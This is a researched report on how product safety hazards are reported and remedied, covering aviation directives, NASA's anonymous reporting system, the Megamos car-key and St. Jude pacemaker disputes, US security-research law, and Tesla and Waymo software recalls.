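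The FAA did not publish the counter's design, but the number fits a common one. A signed 32-bit counter runs out of room after 2³¹ steps, or 2,147,483,648. If it counts hundredths of a second, the calculation is:

- 2,147,483,648 ÷ 100 = about 21,474,836 seconds
- 21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 248.55 days

The Therac-25 had a counter error of the same kind. The FAA issued its directive on Boeing's software on May 1, 2015, without waiting for public comments. It ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days while Boeing prepared new software. An airline that missed one shutdown would still have stayed just below the limit, because two intervals add up to 240 days.

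The Airbus A320 directive of November 2025 followed an incident on October 30, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Airbus traced the likely cause to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt an aircraft up, down and sideways. The company concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer's latest software.

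On November 28, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring them to fix affected aircraft before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but most needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours. By December 1, about a month after the incident, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

In the 787 and A320 cases, the manufacturer accepted the hazard and had an easy remedy available. The first MAX directive came even faster, nine days after the Lion Air crash, but it failed. The 787 and A320 directives removed the condition that caused the fault, while the MAX directive relied on pilots to handle the fault. A binding order speeds up whatever remedy the regulator chooses, even one based on a wrong diagnosis.

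### Reporting without punishment

Directives depend on someone noticing the hazard and being willing to report it. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

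The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts may call the sender of a report to ask for details. They then remove identifying details, return the strip of the form that identifies the sender as proof that the report was sent, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If a report points to an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can correct it.

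FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person broke the rule unintentionally, has no recent violations, and sent the report within ten days.

The system also received complaints about the MAX. In November 2018 an American captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Two other reports described the nose dropping after the crew engaged the autopilot. MCAS does not operate with the autopilot on, so those events probably had another cause. NASA collects such reports without verifying them, and it cannot ground an aircraft or force a manufacturer to answer. The captain's complaint became widely known only after the second crash.

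The system would have done little for Santamarta, though some proposals for AI reporting take it as a model. It serves people in aviation who report what happened in their own work. It waives FAA penalties, whereas security researchers worry about lawsuits over copyright, breach of contract or computer crime. The waiver also covers only unintentional violations, and researchers probe systems on purpose. The Atlantic Council's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2019), a survey of the sector, found strong agreement that good-faith researchers were good for aviation, but respondents found the legal position and the process for reporting vulnerabilities unclear or difficult to navigate.

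## What happened when manufacturers took researchers to court?

Boeing accused Santamarta's firm of irresponsibility but did not sue. Two other manufacturers went to court. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English judge to stop three academics from publishing their full paper on a car-key chip, and the paper did not appear for two years. In 2016 St. Jude Medical, an American maker of pacemakers, sued a security firm and a short seller over a report on its devices, and four months later the FDA confirmed that the devices were vulnerable. American law has since become more favorable to security researchers, but the changes would probably not have prevented either lawsuit.

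### The chip in the car key

The chip, called Megamos Crypto, sits in the head of a car key and proves to the immobiliser that the right key is present. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used it. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales created the chip's secret algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to a Swiss chip maker, EM Microelectronic. EM sold the chips to Delphi, which built immobilisers for Volkswagen and other carmakers.

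Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege began their study at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Local police had told them about car thefts that nobody could explain, and suspected that the thieves were using diagnostic tools to get past the immobiliser. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describe what happens when a driver switches on the ignition:

1. The car reads the chip's identity number.
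2. The car sends a random number, plus 28 bits that it calculates from that number and a 96-bit secret key. The car and the chip both store this key.
3. The chip makes the same calculation. If the results match, it replies with 20 more bits.
4. The car checks the reply and lets the engine start.

Guessing a 96-bit key outright would mean trying up to 2⁹⁶ values. But the algorithm's working memory has only 56 bits, so an attacker who records two successful exchanges has far less to search:

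1. Take all 2⁵⁶ possible states of the memory at one point in the first exchange.
2. Discard every state that would not produce the last 15 bits of the chip's reply. This leaves 2⁵⁶⁻¹⁵ = 2⁴¹ states.
3. Run the algorithm backwards to the start of the exchange. The attacker has to guess seven bits of the key along the way with nothing to check them against, which gives 2⁴¹⁺⁷ = 2⁴⁸ candidate keys.
4. Test the candidates on the second exchange. It carries 48 bits of information, so on average only one key survives.

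The researchers estimated that a specialised code-breaking machine could do this in less than two days.

Carmakers had also configured many of the chips badly, which made two quicker attacks possible. Some chips had unlocked memory or a publicly known default PIN, so an attacker could overwrite the key in 16-bit pieces and learn its original value from how the chip responded. This took about 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start several cars. Other keys began with 32 zeros, and a laptop with a large table prepared in advance could recover such a key in a few minutes.

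### Why Volkswagen won

The researchers got the algorithm from Tango Programmer, a locksmith's tool from the Bulgarian company Scorpio that cost about €1,000, according to *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a lawyer's note on the case. The tool's software contained the algorithm in heavily disguised form, and they extracted it so they could study it. They could instead have paid a laboratory around €50,000 to slice open a chip and read its circuits.

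The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to publish at a conference nine months later, in August 2013. Communications of the ACM gives six months as normal practice for hardware. EM reacted slowly. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on May 23, 2013, and went to the High Court in London. It could sue there because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February.

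Volkswagen sued for breach of confidence. English law lets people take apart a product they have bought and use what they learn, but it can stop them from using a secret if they knew, or should have known, that somebody obtained it improperly. The case therefore depended on how Scorpio had got the algorithm, which the academics did not know. They could probably use it if Scorpio had extracted it by slicing a chip, but if someone had leaked it, they might be misusing a stolen secret.

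In June 2013, Volkswagen asked Mr Justice Birss for a temporary order blocking publication until a full trial, so he did not have to reach a final decision. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that a judge should be very reluctant to block publication unless the claimant is likely to win at trial. Birss added Thales to the case as the algorithm's probable owner, and thought that either Thales or Volkswagen would win. He also thought the software's origins were doubtful enough that the academics should have noticed.

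Birss then weighed academic freedom against the risk of theft. He accepted that academic speech was valuable, but so was "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also thought the order left the academics a good deal to say, since they could still announce that they had derived the algorithm and found an attack based on its weakness. The companies also now knew about the problem. At a meeting that month, EM and Delphi had asked the academics to leave Definition 3.8 out of the paper, and they had refused. Birss did not blame them for Volkswagen's late discovery, but he called their talk of responsible disclosure a "self-justification".

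The ruling drew sharp criticism. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote that the judge, Birss, had misunderstood responsible disclosure, leaving the disclosure deadline out of his definition. In Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, the computer scientist Ed Felten, whom the record industry had threatened to sue over a similar paper in 2001, wrote that he suspected Volkswagen mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Birss had written that he would have refused the order if he had thought that was its purpose.

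The risk of theft was real, but the order could only partly reduce it. Verdult and colleagues wrote that none of the locksmiths' tools could recover a chip's secret key, so the full paper would have given thieves something new. But according to Bitdefender, the researchers said the software containing the algorithm had been online since 2009. A skilled criminal could have extracted the algorithm as the researchers did and looked for the same weaknesses.

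A Dutch court had already decided a similar case the other way. In 2008 the chip maker NXP tried to stop the same Radboud group from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in public transport cards. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said it had informed NXP and the Dutch government at once and had held back details since March to give them time to act. The judge allowed publication, citing freedom of expression and the care the researchers had taken. According to Communications of the ACM, Volkswagen would probably not have won in the Netherlands.

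### What had been fixed by 2015?

The academics withdrew the whole paper, although the court had blocked only its key sections. Verdult gave a talk at the conference without describing the flaw in the algorithm. The group also published a notice (2013) with a cryptographic hash of the paper, a kind of fingerprint that would later let them prove what the original contained.

The paper appeared in August 2015 with the full algorithm except for Definition 3.8, the formula that turns the chip's internal state into output. Two of the suppliers, EM and Delphi, had asked the researchers to remove that formula in June 2013, before the ruling. The two sides ended up very close to that proposal, though Volkswagen might not have accepted it at the time.

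The delay achieved little for cars already on the road. Verdult and colleagues understood that the industry had taken measures against the two quick attacks, which relied on bad settings. The attack on the algorithm itself was still possible, and they said only a complete redesign would stop it. The Next Web (2015) also reported that no simple update could replace the weak cryptography. A better chip would have cost at most a dollar more per key, but cars already sold would have needed new electronics as well as new keys. NL Times (2015) reported that Volkswagen and the Dutch car industry's association acknowledged the problem when the paper came out.

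Owners also had to wait for helpful advice. Anyone with a suitable reader could protect a badly configured key from the 30-minute attack by locking its memory. The weak settings were not part of the legal dispute, so the researchers could probably have published this advice in 2013, but they withdrew it with everything else. The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal* reported in 2015 that four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking. It is unclear how many of those thefts involved an attack on this chip.

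### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

MedSec, a small security firm in Miami, found serious flaws in St. Jude's pacemakers and defibrillators in 2016. Without telling St. Jude, it took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm run by the short seller Carson Block, which bet that St. Jude's shares would fall. MedSec's payment depended partly on how much the bet earned.

Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, said St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have covered up a private report. She expected criticism for abandoning normal practice but argued that nothing else would make the company act. The arrangement also let MedSec recover the cost of its research.

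Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016. The weak point was Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data from a patient's implant to the clinic. According to the report, an attacker could use one to drain an implant's battery or make the implant malfunction, which it called a "crash". Muddy Waters left out the technical details an attacker would need. It predicted that St. Jude could lose nearly half its revenue for about two years while it repaired its products. St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day. The timing was awkward for the company because Abbott had agreed to buy it for about $25 billion.

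St. Jude called the report false and misleading. A few days later, a team at the University of Michigan led by Kevin Fu, a specialist in medical device security, questioned the evidence for the crash attack. The report had presented error messages on a screen as a sign that an implant had failed. Fu's team got the same messages from a properly working device on a laboratory bench because its wires were not connected to a heart. The team concluded that the messages did not prove the report's claim, but did not conclude that the report was wrong.

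On September 7 St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec, Block, Bone and a cardiologist who had advised MedSec. The company alleged defamation, false advertising and a conspiracy to manipulate its share price. The defendants responded by hiring another security firm, Bishop Fox, to produce more evidence. Bishop Fox reported in October that it had taken control of St. Jude implants from about three metres away and could make them deliver shocks or stop treatment. Its report did not settle the dispute, because it was working for the defendants.

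On January 9, 2017, five days after Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude, the FDA confirmed that someone could tamper with the transmitter and use it to drain an implant's battery or trigger inappropriate shocks. The agency knew of no patient harmed this way. St. Jude began sending a security patch to the transmitters over the network the same day.

In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter after inspecting St. Jude's factory in California. The letter dealt partly with a separate battery fault, but it also showed that St. Jude had known about some of its security problems for years. In 2014 the company had commissioned an outside assessment, which identified a universal unlock code built into its defibrillators' security as a hazard. The FDA found that St. Jude had not properly included the assessment's results in its own risk estimates.

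The patch protected the transmitters, but the implants still accepted commands from unauthorised equipment. In August 2017 Abbott recalled 465,000 American pacemakers so that clinics could install software that checks where commands come from. An update for defibrillators followed in April 2018. The lawsuit ended without a trial, so no court decided which of the report's claims were true.

### Did the bet corrupt the disclosure?

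Muddy Waters stood to gain from alarming investors, and it seems to have exaggerated. Its crash claim went further than the published evidence. Its revenue forecast was wrong, since St. Jude kept selling its devices and Abbott still bought the company.

The bet also made coordinated disclosure almost impossible. If MedSec had warned St. Jude first, the company could have prepared a patch and announced it together with the flaw, and the shares might hardly have moved. MedSec didn't, so patients learned about the danger before anyone could remove it. MedSec's cardiologist advised them to unplug their transmitters, which would have blocked one route for an attack but also cut off the monitoring that alerts doctors to heart problems. The FDA later told patients to keep the transmitters plugged in to receive the patch.

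In MedSec's defence, the main finding was right and repairs came quickly by industry standards. The transmitters had a patch in under five months and the pacemakers in a year, whereas Medtronic took years to deal with its programmers and insulin pumps. The FDA's warning letter also supports Bone's suspicion, because a company that had not dealt properly with an assessment it had paid for might well have ignored a report from strangers.

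But MedSec never tested whether St. Jude would act on a private report. Animas had responded promptly to one that same year. MedSec could have given St. Jude the findings with a fixed publication date, as Miller and Valasek did with Fiat Chrysler, and it would have lost only a few months if the company did nothing. This weakens the argument that nothing else was working. The argument would be much stronger for a finder who had reported privately and waited out a deadline.

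It is also hard to tell how much the fall in the share price contributed. Publicity, the FDA's investigation and a new owner all put pressure on St. Jude at around the same time, and a public report without a bet against the stock would have led to at least the first two.

### What American law now allows

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress had films and music in mind, but the software in a car or a pacemaker is copyrighted too, so a researcher who bypassed a lock to read it risked a lawsuit. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in October 2015 exempted good-faith security research on cars and consumer devices, and on medical implants and their home monitors.

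The exemption applied only if researchers obtained the device lawfully, worked in a setting designed to avoid harm, and used the results mainly to improve security. They could not test an implant that a patient was using. For cars and implants, the exemption took effect only in October 2016, too late to cover the Jeep hack or MedSec's report. Later rounds extended it to other kinds of device and dropped the condition that the research not break any other law.

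Carmakers and software companies had opposed the exemptions. The EPA had also opposed them because it feared that car owners would use access to the software to defeat emission controls. It sent its objection in July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen of using software to defeat emission controls in its own cars.

A second change came in May 2022, when the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption, and it excludes people who look for flaws to extort money from a product's owner. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, or stop a company from suing. A later administration could also withdraw it without Congress's approval.

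Companies can protect researchers with a safe-harbour clause, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the company's disclosure policy. The clause binds only the company that writes it, so Volkswagen and Thales could still have gone to court if EM had made this promise in 2012. Researchers can also ask the company for permission in advance. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that consent removes most of the legal risk but may let the company steer the work.

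None of this would have helped the defendants in the two cases much. Volkswagen sued in England over a trade secret, and St. Jude sued over what the report said about its products. The American reforms cover access to a device or computer, and leave companies free to sue over confidentiality, contracts or defamation. The British government promised in late 2025 to revise its hacking law, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), published by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for safe-harbour clauses.

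### Do legal threats change what researchers do?

Evidence of legal pressure on researchers was long mostly anecdotal, and industry groups used this to argue against the copyright exemption. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage (who had earlier helped hack the Impala) and colleagues tried to measure this pressure. Four established researchers, two at universities and two independent, wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software to ask for permission to test a product.

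Only 15 companies agreed, and all but two set conditions. Four wanted editorial control over what the researchers published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement, as Boeing later did with IOActive. Among the companies whose responses the study could analyse, 13 of 33 said yes to an academic but only 2 of 20 to an independent researcher. The organisers also had trouble finding people to send the letters after two candidates withdrew because they feared companies would retaliate.

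The same team surveyed 110 vulnerability researchers, of whom 22% had received a legal threat and under 2% had been sued. Over 38% agreed that legal worries had led them to avoid studying a particular product. One researcher had kept quiet about a vulnerability for ten years. Only about one in twelve people invited gave usable answers, and those who had been threatened may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

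Threats seem to have less effect after the work is done than before. For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists, about half of whom had received legal threats. Of those threatened, 63% did not change or retract anything. But 44% of all respondents said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work, and some of them had never received one. People who left the field after a threat were unlikely to answer either survey, so both may miss the worst effects.

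Interviews help explain why the reforms have not removed researchers' fear. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States, covering 130 projects and incidents, and eight lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. The researchers named contract law as a risk far more often than any hacking law, because a product's terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a flaw. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, adds that researchers found the copyright exemption useful but not always enough to reassure them. Even a weak threat can leave a researcher with months of worry and legal fees, though lawyers said a firm reply sometimes made a company back down.

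Some of the researchers had abandoned projects. Others had finished their work but kept the vulnerabilities to themselves, so the manufacturer didn't know what to fix, and criminals or foreign governments could steal or buy the findings. A stranger offered one of these researchers a large sum to hand over a collection of vulnerabilities and stay silent about it. The researcher declined but admitted to having considered the offer.

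## When is a quiet patch enough, and what does a recall add?

A manufacturer that accepts a finding still has to decide whom to tell. If it can update the software remotely, it may be able to remove a hazard without owners or regulators learning of it, much as AI developers sometimes change a model without announcing it. A quiet patch may do little harm when the fault is minor and the company can correct every product itself. A recall matters more when people have been hurt or the correction might not work, because it creates a public record of the hazard and the promised remedy. Tesla, which updates its cars over the air, has been central to this question since 2021.

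### What the law requires

A US carmaker must hold a recall when it or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. The remedy can be the same software update that the company would have sent anyway. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) and a letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2021) set out what the company must do in addition:

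- Report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The report identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and describes the planned remedy.
- Write to owners within 60 days of filing the report. If the remedy is not ready by then, the company must write again when it is.
- Provide the remedy free of charge.
- Tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then annually for three.

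NHTSA can also seek penalties when a company delays or mishandles a recall, as it did with Fiat Chrysler in 2015. A company that ignores the agency's questions risks a separate fine, which in 2021 could reach $22,992 a day and about $115 million in total.

### Tesla's update without a recall

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some cars an update to Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The update helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, alert the driver and slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), regulators were already investigating a series of crashes in which Teslas had steered themselves into parked vehicles.

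On October 12, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why not. The agency wrote that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. It also asked whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

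An update that makes a car safer does not prove the car was defective before. If regulators treated every improvement as an admission of a defect, carmakers might hold improvements back. NHTSA's rule avoids this because it depends on whether the old behaviour posed an unreasonable risk. But the manufacturer usually makes that judgement first, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

### The recall of two million cars

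NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla about Autopilot in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on December 12. Tesla's report conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), the company nevertheless disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The over-the-air remedy had five parts:

1. An optional setting that let drivers switch on Autopilot with one pull of a lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.
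2. Stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and signs away from motorways.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on.
4. A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.
5. Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in some circumstances. It immediately opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency did so because it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip, and five crashed after the driver accidentally overrode the steering while the cruise control stayed on.

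NHTSA also tested the update with the camera that watches the driver covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had sent two other updates outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, and it asked Tesla why the recall didn't include them.

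The 20 crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because more than 1.8 million cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. NHTSA asked Tesla how far cars had travelled on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would let it compare crash rates. The camera test is better evidence of a weakness, though only in one part of the remedy. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

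### How many cars does a remedy reach?

A remote update reaches far more cars than a repair that requires a visit to a dealer. For recalls by major carmakers from 2018 to 2022, NHTSA calculated an average completion rate of 62.1% by the fifth quarterly report. In a recall of the same size as Tesla's, that rate would give:

- Cars repaired: 2,031,220 × 0.621 = about 1,261,000
- Cars still unrepaired: 2,031,220 − 1,261,000 = about 770,000

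NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 1,998,849 cars by its fifth report, which left 32,371.

| | Completion rate at the fifth report | Cars without the remedy, out of 2,031,220 |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall, 2018–2022 | 62.1% | About 770,000 |
| Recalls in which no car was over three years old | 84.1% | About 323,000 |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall | 98.4% | 32,371 |

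The second row matters because the average understates how often newer cars get physical repairs, since their owners visit dealers more often. Speed also helps, with recalls reaching roughly 80% of cars when a remedy is ready within 60 days, compared with about 50% when owners have to wait a year.

Tesla's other recalls show the same contrast. By mid-2026, it had remedied 99.3% of 1.85 million cars whose software might not detect an unlatched bonnet, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). It had remedied 75% (365 of 487) of the cars with air bags that might tear, which required a physical repair, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026).

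These are the manufacturers' own counts, and NHTSA says it cannot verify them. A car counts as "remedied" once it has received the remedy, so Tesla could count a car even if its driver never turned on the one-pull setting.

### The case for a quiet patch

A recall doesn't have to delay a fix, though speed is the most obvious argument for patching quietly. Tesla reached nearly every car during a formal recall, and a company can also send the update first and complete the paperwork afterwards. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, did this after its cars passed stopped school buses. It finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025, and decided on December 2 to hold a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

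Secrecy can also protect users, but only if the fault is one that attackers could exploit. More than 209,000 Teslas still lacked the Autopilot update at the end of March 2024. If the update had fixed a security flaw, publishing the technical details in December would have put those cars at risk. This is a reason to delay publishing the details until most cars have the update, but not to hide permanently that a hazard existed.

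The argument about needless alarm is stronger for small faults. In 2009 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised a recall of General Motors vans whose seat-belt chime stopped a fraction of a second too early, even though a warning light stayed on much longer. It called the benefits of NHTSA's recall programme "dubious and largely unproven" and put the cost to carmakers at about $3 billion a year. Much of that money presumably paid for parts and labour, which a remote update does not need. But owners who receive many trivial recall notices may still start ignoring serious ones.

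NHTSA has accepted updates without a recall in two recent Tesla cases. One concerned Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a car around a car park by phone. NHTSA opened an investigation on January 6, 2025, and Tesla sent its first updates nine days later. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) records 97 crashes, almost all with minor damage and none with injuries. The agency closed the case in April 2026, after all affected owners had received Tesla's six updates.

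The other case concerned "phantom braking", in which cars slowed suddenly on clear roads. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) says that Tesla sent updates in February and March 2022, and that reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026. The updates may not account for all of the decline, because complaints had risen around the time of news coverage and may have fallen as attention faded.

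NHTSA stressed in both cases that it had not ruled out a safety defect. Its investigations also did some of what a recall would have done, since the agency obtained Tesla's data and published an account of the problem and the updates. These cases therefore support patching minor hazards without a recall, but they provide little evidence about patches that no regulator knows about.

### What a quiet patch hides

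Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires a driver to supervise it. It relies on cameras, which can fail in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an update to detect poor visibility on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

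A recall would have required Tesla to identify the affected cars, report how many it had updated, and tell owners that the old system might not warn them in time. Someone who had crashed in bright sun could then have asked whether the software contributed. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA (2026) has since moved to a more detailed investigation, which covers the state of the update and six more recent incidents.

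A quiet patch also deprives competitors of useful information. A carmaker that reads a public report of a camera failing in glare can check its own cars for the same weakness. Regulators can check other manufacturers' cars too, as NHTSA did after the Jeep recall when it examined similar radios in Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen cars.

The Waymo case shows the value of having a remedy on record. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Five happened after Waymo assured the district in a letter of November 5, 2025, that certain updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still sending the recall fix to its fleet until November 17, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet.

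In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it could deliver the remedy to every car, but the remedy still did not work. Waymo's earlier recall gave NHTSA a specific claim and a completion date to judge later incidents against.

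### Do companies learn from recalls?

A recall might also teach a company to build safer products. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) asked whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or from those a regulator orders. An order might shock a complacent company into investigating its problems, but it might also make managers defensive, so that they do only the minimum.

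Haunschild and Rhee studied every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. They used the method of learning-curve research, treating a company's past recalls as experience and its later recall rate as performance. Voluntary recalls reduced later involuntary recalls more than mandated recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attributed this at least partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls. The effect also differed between specialist carmakers and those with broad product ranges.

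This is not strong evidence that regulators should leave companies alone. A company may have fewer involuntary recalls because its cars are safer, or because it has learned to act before the regulator orders it to. Companies that recall cars willingly may also be better run in other ways. It can also be hard to tell voluntary recalls from involuntary ones. Tesla filed its own Autopilot recall, but after two months of meetings with NHTSA and without accepting the agency's findings.

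Later research has not settled the question. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a 2017 study of food recalls, reports that earlier findings on how recall experience affects future recalls were mixed. *Hiding in the Herd* complicates the favourable view of voluntary action. It examined the timing of 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

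The researchers suggest that clustering may help explain delays, because a company may wait to announce a recall until a competitor has announced one. Clusters could also form for a better reason, if one company's recall prompts others to check their own cars. Either way, companies appear to respond to each other's public recalls. They could not do so if the first company had patched its cars quietly.

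## Which institutional conditions produced genuine fixes?

Public recalls are one of several pressures that can push a manufacturer towards a genuine fix. In the cases so far, the best repairs came when someone outside the company checked the remedy and, usually, a regulator was ready to stop sales or use of the product. Publicity and remote updates often brought a remedy sooner but did not ensure that it worked.

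### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on seven conditions:

- Proof: someone had shown the hazard on a real product, in a test or through accidents.
- Public: people could read about the hazard, with the maker's name, before a working remedy existed.
- Stop power: a regulator used or threatened a power to stop sales or use.
- Remote: the maker could deliver the remedy over a network.
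- Channel: the maker had staff who answered the finder's report.
- Legal cover: the finder had some protection from lawsuits or prosecution.
- Checked: someone outside the company examined the remedy.

The last column shows the results of the three tests of a genuine fix, in order: whether the remedy blocks the hazard, reaches the products in use, and holds up when outsiders test it. "Part" means partly, a question mark means public evidence does not settle the matter, and a dash means the condition does not apply. Times start when someone first warned the maker or when public signs of trouble first appeared.

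| Case | Proof | Public | Stop power | Remote | Channel | Legal cover | Checked | Time to remedy | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No | Yes | 9 months | Yes, yes, yes |
| Therac-25 | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | – | Yes | 2 years | Yes, yes, yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | 2 years | Yes, yes, yes |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | Part | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | Nearly 3 years | Yes, ?, yes |
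| Airbus A320 | Yes | Part | Yes | No | – | – | ? | 1 month | Yes, yes, ? |
| GM OnStar | Yes | Part | No | Late | No | No | ? | Nearly 5 years | Yes, yes, ? |
| Medtronic programmers | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | ? | Yes | 3 years | Yes, yes, ? |
| Kia website, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | Part | ? | 2 months | Yes, yes, ? |
| St. Jude implants | Yes | Yes | No | Part | – | No | ? | 5 to 20 months | Yes, ?, ? |
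| Medtronic insulin pumps | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | ? | Nearly 8 years | Yes, ?, ? |
| Animas pump | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Part | 5 months | Part, part, yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | Yes | Over 2 years | Part, yes, ? |
| Hyundai and Kia thefts | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | – | Yes | 2 years | Part, no, part |
| Waymo school buses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | Yes | None that worked | No, yes, no |
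| Megamos car keys | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | – | None for cars already sold | No, no, no |
| Boeing 787 | No | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No | No | ? | ?, ?, ? |

In 15 of the 16 cases, the flaw was proven on a real product. The exception is the Boeing 787, where the dispute has never ended. Such proof therefore cannot explain why some fixes worked and others did not, although demonstrations did change minds at AECL and, in the case of the programmers, at Medtronic.

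Publicity was neither sufficient nor necessary for a fix. Medtronic's insulin pumps stayed in use for nearly eight years after a public demonstration, while Kia repaired its website before the public knew of any problem. Publicity, or a publication date, most clearly affected the timing of fixes, as with the Jeep.

Regulators stopped the sale or use of a product, or threatened to, in four cases, and all four ended with a remedy that blocked the hazard. But using this power effectively depends on how well the regulator understands the fault, as the FAA's first order on the 737 MAX and CARB's approval of Audi's larger diesels showed. The power also seems to do little when it isn't used, since the FDA had authority over every medical device in the table but pressed for a halt only with the Therac-25. The Jeep got a good fix without a halt, although Fiat Chrysler was facing a large penalty over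 other recalls at the time.

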